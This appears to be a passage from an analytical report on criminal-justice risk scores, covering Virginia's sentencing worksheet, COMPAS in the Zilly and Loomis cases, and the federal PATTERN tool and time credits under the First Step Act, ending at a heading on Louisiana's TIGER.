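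Imai and colleagues, several of whom worked on the Dane County trial, now treat this as a basic flaw in risk scores. They sort defendants into four types, according to what would happen under each decision:

| Type | If released without cash bail | If given cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Hopeless | New arrest | New arrest |
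| Backlash | No new arrest | New arrest |

A perfect risk score would put the preventable and hopeless defendants together at the top, although cash bail helps only with the preventable ones. It would put the safe and backlash defendants together at the bottom, although bail would do far more damage to the second group. ("Hopeless" here means only that the choice about bail makes no difference. Such a man might do well with some other kind of help.)

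Nobody can observe a person's type, because each defendant gets only one decision. Imai and colleagues therefore propose values for each decision and outcome that can be added together. An analyst then needs only the average rate of new arrests that each decision would produce among similar people, not each person's type. Imai and colleagues use this framework to evaluate decisions, not to build a score that a court could adopt.

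Utah's raw figures cover defendants whom the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) would have recommended releasing, but whose judges did not see the assessment. Within two years, police rearrested 9.8% of those released without cash bail and 14.0% of those given cash bail. The judges may have noticed real danger in the police affidavits and set bail for the riskier defendants. Or bail may have kept some defendants in jail long enough to lose jobs and homes, and made them more likely to offend. A risk score built on those records would not distinguish between these explanations.

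## Sentencing by risk score in Virginia and Wisconsin

After a conviction, a court may try to reform the offender as well as confine him, and it usually has more options than the two in the New York bail model. A judge might order probation with drug treatment, a few months in a local jail or several years in a state prison. Virginia and Wisconsin both show judges a risk score before sentencing. Virginia built its own tool to keep low-risk people out of prison, while Wisconsin adopted a commercial product designed for prison and probation staff.

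### Virginia's worksheet for nonviolent offenders

When Virginia's legislature abolished parole in 1994, violent offenders faced longer prison terms, which the state could not easily afford. *Assessing Risk* describes risk assessment as a way to make room by sending fewer nonviolent offenders to prison. The legislature set a goal of diverting the lowest-risk quarter of nonviolent offenders who would otherwise go to prison, and it wanted the state's sentencing commission to identify them. The tool was therefore part of a plan for confinement from the start. Greenwood had proposed a similar reallocation of prison cells for California, and Visher had suggested that such scores might work better for deciding whom not to imprison.

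The law professor Erin Collins describes the drug-offence version of the worksheet in *Punishing Risk*. It gives points for sex, age at the time of the offence, earlier juvenile adjudications and adult felony convictions, and any arrest or confinement in the previous 12 months. Until 2013 it also counted marital status and employment. The score is meant to predict whether a person will be convicted of a new felony within three years. Staff complete the worksheet only for people for whom the sentencing guidelines recommend prison, excluding anyone who has an earlier violent felony or sold an ounce or more of cocaine. If the total is below the cut-off, the guidelines recommend an alternative sentence, which the judge can refuse.

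The legislature set a target share of offenders to divert rather than a maximum level of risk. A commission that has to divert a quarter of a group will tend to set the cut-off so that a quarter score below it, even if people just under the cut-off reoffend fairly often. In practice, the recommendation came to cover many more people, with 47.5% of those assessed scoring low enough for it in the 2014 fiscal year.

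An "alternative" in Virginia means any sentence short of state prison, such as probation, community service, daily reporting, a drug programme or local jail. Jail was one of the most common alternatives in 2011, and someone "diverted" there is still locked up, though usually for less time. The worksheet doesn't help a judge choose among these sentences. The commission decided that assessing needs was a job for probation officers and the Department of Corrections, so it left needs off the worksheet. A low score is therefore a reason for less incapacitation, but it doesn't include a plan for rehabilitation.

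Judges rejected the recommendation more often than they followed it. Of every 1,000 people assessed in 2014, about 475 scored below the cut-off, but only about 180 received an alternative sentence. The other 295 went to prison. Researchers at the University of Virginia found that the tool had failed to divert thousands of low-risk people, according to AP's *Reports* (2018). Some judges may have thought the crimes deserved prison. Others may have had no alternative available, since a judge can't order drug treatment in a county with no treatment places.

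### How judges responded to the scores

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines felony sentences and reoffending before and after Virginia's judges began to see risk scores. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

Part of the explanation is that sentences got longer for people with higher scores and shorter for people with lower scores, as Stevenson and Doleac report in the 2019 version of the paper. Suppose that 40 low scorers each serve six months less than before and 60 high scorers each serve four months more. Both changes total 240 months, so the state needs as many cells as it did before. A worksheet that only recommends leniency might still lead to longer sentences for high scorers, because a judge who sees no recommendation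 learns that the person did not qualify for one.

Judges also used the scores less over time, and they departed from the recommendations in consistent ways. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the results, a defendant's age, marital status, job and race all helped to predict a departure. Only race was linked to harsher sentences, with black defendants getting longer terms than the recommendations implied. This may reflect bias among judges.

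Judges' leniency towards young defendants is the most revealing departure, because youth raises a person's risk but lowers their blame. Offending is most common in the late teens and early twenties and falls with age, so a tool that predicts new convictions will give young people more points. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, on the view that a 19-year-old is more impulsive than a 45-year-old and less responsible for what he does. If the two commit the same theft and have the same record, the worksheet is more likely to recommend prison for the younger man, even though he is usually considered less to blame.

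Better statistics would not remove this conflict. Dropping age from the worksheet would make the predictions worse, because age is one of its most important inputs. If the developer keeps age and judges discount it, the court loses much of the same accuracy. Stevenson and Doleac think this limits what risk assessment can achieve at sentencing. They also suggest that researchers may have overestimated how often judges make bad predictions, because a judge who releases a risky 19-year-old may know the risk well and think he deserves another chance.

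Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if every judge had followed the worksheet. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have risen slightly. Virginia's legislature had wanted roughly this tradeoff. The estimate is tentative because it rests on the assumption that the people judges imprisoned would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges imprisoned some of them because of dangers the worksheet missed, reoffending would have risen more.

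### COMPAS and the case of Paul Zilly

Northpointe, a company now called equivant, developed Wisconsin's tool, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), in 1998. According to the company's guide, COMPAS is meant to help corrections departments place people, manage them and plan their treatment. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose it as the statewide tool in 2012. Judges see the results because staff attach them to the presentence report, which gives the court background on the defendant.

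Staff fill in COMPAS from the person's criminal file and an interview. The resulting report shows risk on three bars, each from 1 to 10, for pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending. A separate part identifies needs in areas such as work, housing and drug use. The risk scores rest largely on criminal history and make limited use of dynamic factors such as criminal friends, according to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). COMPAS as a whole therefore resembles the Level of Service tools, but the risk bars, which a judge is most likely to notice, are more like a static scale.

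The department tells its staff that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. It expects staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases and encourages them to override it when they do.

Paul Zilly pleaded guilty in 2013 to stealing a lawnmower. Under a plea deal, the prosecutor recommended a year in jail followed by supervision. But Zilly had scored high for violent reoffending and medium for general reoffending on a risk assessment, which the judge called "about as bad as it could be". The judge rejected the deal and imposed two years in prison and three years of supervision.

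Zilly appealed, and Tim Brennan, one of the creators of COMPAS, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. He was interested in reducing crime, not in punishment, and had wanted to keep the software out of the courts, though he later became more open to its use there. The judge then cut Zilly's prison term to 18 months and said he would probably have imposed that term originally if he had not seen the scores.

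By the judge's account, the scores added six months to Zilly's sentence. They explain only part of the gap between the deal and the sentence, since the judge would have exceeded the prosecutor's recommendation anyway. Under the risk-need-responsivity doctrine, the same high score would have been a reason to give Zilly more intensive help. The judge instead used it to set a prison term, and the extra time in prison was incapacitation, whatever the software was designed for.

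*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, made Zilly's case widely known. It also tested the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Only 20% of the people whom COMPAS marked as likely to commit a violent crime did so within two years. Among people who were not charged with new crimes, the tool had marked black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants.

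Northpointe disputed the analysis and defended the accuracy of its test. In 2020 two of its researchers, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, responded to academic critics. They stressed that COMPAS assesses needs as well as risk, and that most of its questionnaire is used only for the needs scales. The algorithm therefore doesn't weigh 137 facts about a person to predict crime, as is commonly believed, but this doesn't help defendants like Zilly, whose judge looked at the risk scores.

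### What Wisconsin's judges may do with a score

Eric Loomis's case gave the Wisconsin Supreme Court a chance to set rules for using risk scores in sentencing. Prosecutors in La Crosse said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. He scored high on all three COMPAS risk measures. His presentence report included a warning that judges should not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how harsh a sentence should be, but the prosecutor urged the judge to consider them. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

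Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had denied him due process. He said he could not check the accuracy of the scores because the company treats its formula as a trade secret. He also objected that the scores described groups, although he had a right to an individual sentence, and that they took account of his sex. A defence expert added that the court did not know whether the tool was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

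The court rejected all three arguments. Loomis could see his scores and check the 21 questions and answers about his record, such as the entry for 12 earlier arrests. A group-based score did not prevent an individual sentence if the judge weighed it with other evidence. And a tool that ignored sex would be less accurate for both men and women, since men reoffend more often. But the court did limit what judges may do:

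| Allowed, as one factor among several | Forbidden |
|---|---|
| Diverting a low-risk person from prison | Deciding whether to incarcerate someone |
| Assessing whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community | Treating the score as decisive on that question |
| Setting the terms of probation or supervision, and the response to violations | Deciding how severe a sentence should be |

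Judges must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score has to list the limits on its use and carry these warnings:

- The company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk people, not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies suggest that the tool rates too many people from minorities as high risk.
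- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population.
- The developers made it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court explained these limits by noting that COMPAS addresses a person's treatment needs and risk of reoffending, while a sentence also has to serve deterrence and retribution. It therefore called risk assessment "a poor fit" for setting the length or severity of a sentence.

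However, the rules are hard to apply consistently. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to incarcerate someone, but may use it to assess whether he would be safe in the community. For a defendant who could get probation, these are nearly the same question, because he goes to prison if the judge concludes that he would not be safe. Collins argues that the distinction cannot be maintained. Loomis's case supports her, because the judge named the risk assessment as one reason to refuse probation and the court upheld the sentence.

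The court could have avoided the problem by letting scores count only in a defendant's favour, as Virginia's worksheet is supposed to. Instead, it relied on the trial judge's later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence on Loomis without COMPAS. Zilly's judge said he would have imposed a different sentence without it, and shortened the term. A judge who wants to protect a sentence from appeal has an obvious reason to say what Loomis's judge said. Judges must also name factors other than the score, but this is fairly easy because almost every defendant with a high score also has a long record.

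The developer of COMPAS, equivant, did not object to the use of its product in sentencing. In the headline of its account of the decision, *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, the company wrote that the court "affirms the use of COMPAS in sentencing".

### Risk within the limits of desert

The usual defence of risk scores at sentencing is limiting retributivism, a theory developed by the legal scholar Norval Morris. It lets supporters of risk assessment accept most of what retributivists believe about punishment. Morris held that desert is too imprecise to determine one correct sentence, but sets an upper limit on a range of punishments that are "not undeserved". Within that range, a judge may consider other things, including the chance of a new crime.

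If any sentence between two and four years would be fair for a burglary, a court could give two years to a burglar who is unlikely to offend again and four to one who probably will. Neither man gets more than he deserves, so the second can complain only that the court showed the first more mercy, not that it is punishing him for a future crime. In a passage that the Wisconsin court quoted, Monahan and Skeem say that risk should never raise a sentence above what the person morally deserves.

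The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts model laws, adopted a version of this idea in its 2017 revision of the Model Penal Code's sentencing provisions. Under the code, sentencing commissions should develop risk tools and build them into their guidelines. People with an unusually low risk could receive a community sentence or a shorter prison term, even where the law would otherwise require prison. The code also permits longer terms for high-risk people, but the Institute says it does not encourage them. It considers risk assessment easiest to justify when used to identify people whose imprisonment would probably prevent no crime.

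The drafters had good statistical grounds for preferring to use scores to reduce sentences, because imprisoning a low-risk person can prevent little crime during the sentence. A high score is not enough to support a longer sentence. There may be crime to prevent, but the score does not measure whether a fourth year in prison would leave the person more or less dangerous after release.

Giving low-risk offenders shorter sentences reduces total prison time only if the court doesn't add as much time to other sentences. Suppose a court used to give 100 burglars three years each, for a total of 300 years. If it now gives the 30 safest two years and leaves the others alone, the total falls to 270. If it also raises the 30 riskiest to four years, the total returns to 300. If it counts 50 people as high risk instead of 30, the total is 320. Limiting retributivism permits all of these policies.

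The upper limit also has to be low enough to constrain the sentence. Loomis faced a maximum of 17 years and six months for fleeing an officer and driving someone else's car. If a court treats the legal maximum as the most that a person deserves, desert will rarely restrain the court, and the score can have a large effect on the sentence. Limiting retributivism is a much better defence of risk scores where sentencing ranges are narrow than where a judge can choose anything from probation to 17 years.

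Supporters also argue, as Greenwood did, that judges already predict how offenders will behave. In *Jurek v. Texas* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court said that any sentencing authority must predict a convicted person's probable conduct when deciding on a punishment. The argument is a fair reply to people who want to remove the tools but keep basing sentences on danger, though it is weaker against those who object to that basis altogether.

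### Reoffending and the effect of a sentence

The law professor Sonja Starr pointed out in 2014 that the tools predict reoffending, not how a particular sentence would change it. This is a particular problem at sentencing, where the choice is rarely between prison and nothing. A judge deciding between two years and four wants to know what the extra two years would achieve.

Starr's point undermines the claim that a high score shows that a longer sentence would make the public safer in the long run. The research on imprisonment covered in connection with Greenwood's proposal gives averages for groups of defendants, and a judge cannot use a risk score to turn those averages into an estimate for one person. Ignoring the score would not help, since a judge's unaided impression of danger does not measure a sentence's effect either. A judge whose only aim is to confine someone for a time can still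 use the score to estimate how much crime that person might otherwise commit.

Starr also objected to some of the factors that tools count. If unemployment adds points, a poor defendant may get a longer sentence than a richer one for the same crime. Counting unemployment may be tolerable when the points lead to job training, but it is much harder to defend when they lead to prison, because a person does not deserve more punishment for being out of work.

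Drawing on the tools' history, Collins compares their use in sentencing to off-label prescribing, in which doctors prescribe a drug for a condition that regulators never approved it for. Corrections staff use a score after a judge has set the punishment, and under the doctrine behind the tools, they identify risk in order to reduce it. At sentencing, the score helps determine the punishment. The LSI-R manual says the tool was never designed "to assist in establishing the just penalty", but Indiana's courts use it at sentencing.

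A score that staff built for treatment becomes a reason for confinement because, according to Collins, probation officers and judges have different options when risk is high. A probation officer can respond to a high score with more appointments and a place on a course. A judge choosing between probation and prison will more naturally read the same score as a warning against probation, and so use it for incapacitation.

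She also thinks that the definition of risk is too broad for sentencing. Many tools count any new arrest or conviction as reoffending, so a "high-risk" person may be someone who will probably shoplift again. Prison staff lose little by including shoplifters in a programme, but a court that treats them as dangerous may lock them up for years to prevent very minor crimes. American courts have done this without risk scores. In *Rummel v. Estelle* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a life sentence under a Texas repeat-offender law for a man whose three thefts came to about $229. Collins fears that courts using broad scores will apply the same reasoning to more people, so sentencing by risk could increase the use of prison.

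The off-label argument is weaker than it first appears, because a new use isn't wrong merely for being new. Collins acknowledges that doctors often prescribe drugs off-label with good results. The argument also doesn't apply to Virginia's worksheet, which the commission made for sentencing. But the worksheet shares the other tools' basic limitation, because it predicts convictions and not the effect of a sentence. This suggests that a tool's original purpose matters less than what it predicts and how the judge uses it. COMPAS scores violent and general reoffending separately, which partly addresses the complaint about breadth, but the Broward County results give little reason to trust the violence score.

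Her concern about how judges read scores is harder to dismiss, because most places that allow scores at sentencing give judges no instructions. Washington State, for example, requires only that the court receive the risk report if it is ready in time. In Kansas, the law itself ties some limits for young offenders to their scores. Since 2017, those with low or moderate scores have faced at most 15 months for some felonies, while those with high scores have faced up to 18, so a high score raises the maximum by three months even if no judge misuses it.

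### How much the scores have changed sentences

Experiments with hypothetical cases suggest that risk scores influence people. When Starr gave 83 law students such a case, a prediction of risk affected the sentences they chose. Judges in real courts seem to respond less. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review found at most modest effects across sentencing and bail.

The most favourable evidence comes from Viljoen and colleagues' analysis of 22 observational studies, as described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Where officials used risk tools, the odds of incarceration were lower (odds ratio 0.63) and the odds of reoffending were slightly lower (0.85). If half of people had gone to jail or prison before a tool was adopted, a ratio of 0.63 would reduce that to about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, which is often a problem when researchers compare courts or periods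 that differ in other ways. For example, a state that adopts a risk tool may also be trying to reduce its prison population by other means. Stevenson and Doleac detected no fall in incarceration in Virginia, which is a reason not to put much weight on the 0.63 figure.

This is awkward for supporters, who promised fewer prisoners and less crime. Virginia's tool could have reduced imprisonment, but judges were free to disregard its recommendations and often did. A legislature that wants low-risk people out of prison may do better to change the sentences for their crimes, or to fund alternatives to prison, than to give judges risk scores.

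If judges mostly ignore the scores, the scores can't have done much to turn sentencing towards incapacitation, and critics' fear that judges would defer to a computer looks exaggerated. Virginia's judges relied on the scores less as they got used to them. They also partly shielded young defendants from a tool that would have sent more of them to prison than their culpability seemed to justify.

Individuals can be harmed even when the average effect is near zero. In Virginia, some people received longer sentences and others shorter ones, and Zilly would have served another six months if he had not appealed. The finding also comes from places where judges are free to disagree with the score. It may not hold where the law removes that freedom, as Louisiana's parole law does by using a score to determine who can apply for release.

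## PATTERN: risk scores and early release in US federal prisons

Officials in federal prisons have much less room to disregard a risk score than Virginia's judges had. Congress passed the First Step Act in December 2018 to reduce reoffending. Under the Act, a prisoner's risk category determines how fast he earns time off and, in most cases, whether he can use it. The Justice Department built the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN) to produce the risk scores.

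Most of the Act's instructions about the system concern rehabilitation. The federal judge Robert Ballou (2025) quotes them in *Delorenzo v. Nunley*, a ruling on a prisoner's challenge to PATTERN. Officials must rate every prisoner as minimum, low, medium or high risk, match programmes to each person's criminogenic needs, and reassess people on factors that "can reasonably be expected to change while in prison". People at every risk level must have a "meaningful opportunity" to move to a lower one.

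### How PATTERN scores a prisoner

PATTERN has four scales, one for general reoffending and one for violent reoffending for each sex. The general scales predict whether a person will be rearrested or returned to federal custody within three years of release. Traffic offences don't count, apart from driving under the influence. The violent scales predict rearrest for an act of violence. The Federal Bureau of Prisons scores each person on both scales for their sex and uses the higher of the two risk categories.

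The points appear in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), the latest annual check on PATTERN by the Justice Department's research agency. Take a man of 27 who arrives in prison for a non-violent offence. He has 8 criminal history points (a federal measure of past sentences), no high school diploma and a drug problem, but no record of violence or escapes. Over three years he breaks no rules, passes a high school equivalency exam, and finishes residential drug treatment, five other courses and a work programme. His score on the men's general scale changes like this:

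| Item | On arrival, aged 27 | Three years later, aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 28 | 21 |
| Criminal history | 24 | 24 |
| Education | 0 | −2 |
| Drug treatment | 0 | −4 |
| Five other courses | 0 | −9 |
| One work programme | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 52 (medium) | 29 (low) |

His score on the violent scale falls from 25 points (medium) to 13 (low). Without the courses, he would have had 45 points on the general scale and stayed in the medium category.

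Someone with a longer record has much less to gain from courses. On the men's general scale, courses can remove at most 20 points: 12 for eleven or more ordinary courses, 4 for residential drug treatment, 2 for a diploma and 2 for two or more work programmes. Age can add 35 points and criminal history 40. If the same man had a criminal history score of 13 or more, he would have 61 points at age 30 before any courses. Completing all of them would bring him down to 41, two points too many for the low category. He would have to wait until he turned 41, when his score would fall by another 7.

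A man with no drug problem automatically loses 6 points, two more than the other man loses for completing residential treatment. With the same age, record and courses, he would score 39 points and fall in the low-risk category. This is reasonable in a forecast, since people who never had a drug problem may well reoffend less than people treated for one, but it is odd in a system meant to encourage treatment.

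### Who can use the time credits

The Act offers 10 days of credit for every 30 days of successful participation in programmes. People in the minimum and low categories earn 5 more days if their risk has not risen over two assessments in a row. The first 365 days of credit bring forward a person's supervised release. Any further credits go towards an earlier move to a halfway house or home confinement. Congress excluded people convicted of certain offences, many of which are violent or sexual.

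A low-risk prisoner who spends 720 days earning credits gets up to 360 days and can use them. A medium-risk prisoner gets 240 days for the same period, but can't use any of them without moving to a lower risk category or getting a warden to approve a petition. The Bureau approved 36 of 304 petitions between February 2023 and February 2025, all from medium-risk people, according to *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress. At the end of 2024, about 25,000 medium- and high-risk people in custody were eligible to earn credits.

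A petitioner has to convince the warden that he is not a danger and is unlikely to reoffend, which is hard to do with a medium or high score. He also needs a clean disciplinary record for at least three years. If staff assigned him a residential programme, he must have completed one within the past five years.

People with the lowest scores gain the most from a law meant to reward change, although under the risk principle the most effort should go to people with the highest scores. Among men released in fiscal 2019, 9.6% of those in the minimum-risk category were rearrested or returned to federal custody within three years, compared with 77.5% of those in the high-risk category, so there was far more reoffending for courses to prevent among high-risk men.

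The restriction makes sense as incapacitation, because releasing a high-risk prisoner a year early probably leads to more crime during that year than releasing a low-risk one. But most high-risk prisoners will be released eventually, and the prospect of leaving sooner might have persuaded some of them to take a course that reduced their risk of reoffending. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how much the courses would reduce that risk, which PATTERN does not estimate.

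Frank Delorenzo, the prisoner in the case before Ballou, was serving 112 months for conspiracy to commit robbery. Between April 2022 and April 2023 his general score fell from 68 to 55, the lowest score in the high category. He had earned 290 days of credit by March 2024, but he calculated that even if he took every available course, he would get no lower than medium before his release. He argued that he therefore had no meaningful opportunity to lower his risk level.

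Ballou dismissed the petition. Although Delorenzo was one point from the medium category, Ballou read the Act as giving prisoners a chance to reduce their classification, "not a meaningful opportunity to reduce their sentences". That is a fair reading of the words, but it leaves a prisoner like Delorenzo with little to gain from moving down a category. The one point may not have been enough to move him, because his violent score was 40, nine points above the top of the medium range on that scale, and prisoners are assigned the higher of their two categories.

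### Whether falling scores show that programmes work

The 2024 review covers 40,293 people who left federal prisons between October 2018 and September 2019. PATTERN was not yet in use, so the reviewers used old records to calculate the score each person would have received. At the last assessment before release, the four scales had AUCs between 0.745 and 0.776, at the upper end of the range for tools of this kind. The AUC for men's general reoffending rose from 0.739 at the first assessment to 0.775 at the last, so accounting for changes during imprisonment improved the predictions.

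Scores also fell. On the general scale, the share of men in the minimum or low category rose from 41.6% at the first assessment to 52.0% at the last. Among people with at least two assessments, about 30% of men and 29% of women moved to a lower general category, and roughly 3% of each moved to a higher one. Ageing accounted for less than half of the average fall in scores, though critics had suspected that it explained most of the movement. For men, it accounted for 32% of the fall in the general score and 47% of the fall in the violent score, compared with 17% and 7% for women. Some of the rest may also reflect the passage of time, because acts of violence and escape attempts count for less as they get older.

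Men whose category fell did better after release:

| Change in general category | Men rearrested or returned within three years |
|---|---|
| Lower at last assessment | 35.5% |
| Same | 47.4% |
| Higher | 64.8% |

These groups started at different risk levels, and the middle row combines men whose risk was always low with men whose risk was always high. The National Institute of Justice therefore also compared people with the same first score. Among men, each one-point increase between the first and last assessments was associated with 6% higher odds of general reoffending. At that rate, a ten-point drop would correspond to a fall in a man's chance of reoffending from 50% to about 36%.

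As with the older studies of changing scores on risk-and-needs tools, the same figures could appear even if the courses had no effect. Suppose that 35% of the men who are determined to stay out of trouble will be rearrested, compared with 55% of the others. If all the determined men enrol and none of the others do, those who took courses will have lower scores and a rearrest rate 20 points lower. A parole officer could still treat a falling score as a sign of lower risk, but it would not justify paying for more courses.

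PATTERN credits people for completing courses associated with less reoffending, whether or not the courses cause it. One of these, Adult Continuing Education, is not on the Bureau's own list of programmes that reduce reoffending or keep low-risk people productive. By September 2025 the Bureau had completed evaluations of only two of its 48 recidivism reduction programmes, with 17 more under way. One of the two covered an anger management course and reported a small effect. Among people who returned to prison, those who had completed the course returned about 20 months after release, and the others after about 17. The report did not state whether the difference was statistically significant, and the comparison excludes everyone who never returned. The Bureau could run a randomised trial by using a lottery to fill places from its waiting lists, since everyone on them has already asked for a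 place.

The time credits may change how well completing a course predicts reoffending. Nobody in the 2024 review could have shortened a sentence under the Act by improving a PATTERN score, so the people who enrolled had other reasons. Now that a lower score can bring earlier release, some people will enrol mainly for that. The points for courses should therefore become a worse guide to reoffending if past completions were mostly a sign of determination, but should lose less accuracy if the courses themselves help.

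### SPARC-13 and the shortage of courses

The Bureau assesses needs with a separate tool, SPARC-13 (Standardized Prisoner Assessment for Reduction in Criminality), even though PATTERN has "Needs" in its name. Prisoners fill in questionnaires about anger, antisocial friends, thinking patterns and family. Staff assess mental health, trauma, medical problems, fitness and leisure, dyslexia, education, work, money and drug use, two of them with the prisoner's help. GAO found that people in prison at the end of 2024 had nearly five needs on average, most often work and money.

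Keeping the risk and needs tools separate has one clear advantage. Under the Level of Service tools, poverty or unemployment can raise a person's risk score. In federal prisons, a long list of needs doesn't in itself delay release, although PATTERN does count education and drug problems.

The drawback is that the plan for a person's needs is only loosely connected to the score that affects his release. Only 10 of the 48 recidivism reduction programmes and one of 73 other approved activities lower a PATTERN score. Someone could follow every recommendation from SPARC-13 without lowering his score.

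The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Validation of the Federal Bureau of Prisons Needs Assessment* (2024) was the first validation of SPARC-13. By GAO's account, it found that some of the assessments did not measure the needs they were supposed to, and it recommended combining SPARC-13 and PATTERN into one system. It also found that, on average, 95% of people with an identified need were not in a programme for it. Bureau officials objected that this figure reflected only a single day, and the validation itself called it provisional.

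Other figures point to a shortage of programmes. GAO examined the records of 139,896 people and found that 23% had completed no programme or activity from 2022 through 2024. It also read the files of 16 prisoners, ten of whom had spent more than two years on a waiting list for at least one programme, though the Bureau holds some courses back until people are close to release. Staff said they were short of classrooms and teachers, and that lockdowns could stop classes for weeks or months. The 2024 review of PATTERN suggests that the problem is old, since about 57% of the people in it left prison with a recorded drug problem and no completed treatment.

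The shortage doesn't prevent people from earning credits, because the Bureau doesn't tie credits to attendance. A prisoner who is eligible under the Act starts earning them once he has arrived at his assigned prison and completed his questionnaires. He stops if, for example, he turns down a recommended programme or goes to disciplinary segregation. Staff at one prison told GAO that they generally didn't record refusals because they didn't want people to lose credits.

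This is fair to prisoners who want a course and can't get one, but it weakens the link Congress wrote into the Act between early release and rehabilitation. Low-risk prisoners can go home early without attending any classes. A high-risk prisoner may still serve his full term even if he finishes every class available to him.

### Objections and the department's answers

Civil rights groups have criticised PATTERN since its release in 2019. The National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice's Continued Review* (2022) collects several of their arguments. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objects first that PATTERN predicts arrests and returns to prison. Arrests partly reflect where and whom police choose to stop, many never lead to a conviction, and people under supervision can return to prison for breaking a technical rule.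 The ACLU and the Justice Action Network, a bipartisan group that helped to pass the Act, want the tool to predict only new convictions.

The ACLU's other main complaint is that age and criminal record dominate the score, which could discourage people from taking courses. It correctly points out that a man under 26 cannot reach the minimum category even if he completes a thousand programmes, since his lowest possible scores are 13 and 9 and the cut-offs are 5 and 7. But he can still reach the low category, which brings the same credits. The man of 30 with a long record and a treated drug problem is a better example, since he can complete everything and still need a warden's approval to use his credits.

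Matthew DeMichele of the research institute RTI International praised PATTERN's accuracy in a statement and also asked how much the factors other than age and criminal history add.

The department has accepted some of these points. In April 2022 the Attorney General raised the cut-off between low and medium on the general scales to let more people earn the extra credits and to reduce racial disparities. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) reports that almost all the disparities shrank. The department admitted that the new cut-offs would not correct the racial errors in the predictions. It did not change the cut-offs on the violent scales, although a medium or high violent score can disqualify a person whose general score is low.

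Those errors remained in the 2024 review. The reviewers compared people who had the same general score:

| Group | Men's reoffending, compared with white men | Women's reoffending, compared with white women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 6.6 points lower | 7.9 points lower |
| Hispanic | 4.3 points lower | 4.4 points lower |
| Asian | 9.3 points lower | 9.9 points lower |
| Native American | 12.5 points higher | 11.1 points higher |

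PATTERN therefore overstates the general risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people and understates that of Native Americans. The result for Asian women could be due to chance, because the sample included only 96 of them. The error for Black men and women had grown since the previous review. The violent scale, however, understates the risk of Black men, who were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be rearrested for violence than white men with the same score.

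These comparisons count rearrests, which uneven policing could distort. The general scale may therefore overstate Black people's risk by more than the table suggests, and some of the gap on the violent scale may not be real. Reconviction data would help settle this, but the department had earlier said it lacked such data and that other federal agencies also counted arrests. In September 2023 the Bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure of reconviction, but in January 2026 GAO reported that it was too soon to know whether the measure would be usable.

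In response to criticism of static factors, the department says that scores do change, and not only through ageing. The 2024 figures support this, but they are averages, and a person's record can still keep him out of the low category whatever he does. The ACLU proposes giving more weight to factors that people can change, but the current weights are supposed to reflect how strongly each factor predicts reoffending. Giving courses more weight would strengthen the incentive to complete them, but it would make PATTERN's predictions less accurate unless the current weights are wrong. Congress could avoid this conflict by letting people use credits for completed courses whatever their score, but some people who are likely to reoffend would then be released early.

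Some conservatives have the opposite worry. In *The First Step Act's Risk and Needs Assessment Program*, the Heritage Foundation warned the department against using PATTERN to shrink the prison population at the expense of public safety. Each change to the cut-offs is open to that criticism because it makes more people eligible without making anyone less likely to reoffend.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

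The Act requires an annual review of the system, but in January 2026 GAO still described the August 2024 review as PATTERN's latest. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA*, the official list of reports under the Act, included no later one at that time. The next review was due to cover people released between October 2019 and September 2020, the first group to include prisoners who had PATTERN scores while inside and may have left early because of them. The pandemic and the unrest of 2020 may have changed whom police arrested, so the results will be hard to compare with earlier years. The Justice Department's duty to send Congress an annual report on the Act expired in 2025, and GAO has asked Congress to consider renewing it.

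Recent policy has concentrated on moving people out once they qualify. GAO found that the Bureau applied all the credits due towards supervised release for 98% of the people it checked. But 21,190 of 29,934 people did not get the full benefit of their credits towards halfway houses and home confinement. Staff blamed a shortage of halfway house beds, among other things. In a follow-up report, *Actions Needed to Better Achieve Financial and Other Benefits of Moving Individuals* (2026), GAO added that the Bureau does not know how many people now in prison could already have moved.

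In May and June 2025 the Bureau told staff to send more eligible people to home confinement. A task force began correcting transfer dates by hand in July, and in August the Bureau introduced new planning dates that combine the Act's credits with time in the community under the older Second Chance Act. On September 24, 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a First Step Act Office, which will oversee the credits, expand programmes and evaluate their results. None of these measures changes PATTERN's points or cut-offs, or lets medium- and high-risk people use their credits without a warden's approval.

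## TIGER in Louisiana: a re-entry tool that became a bar to parole

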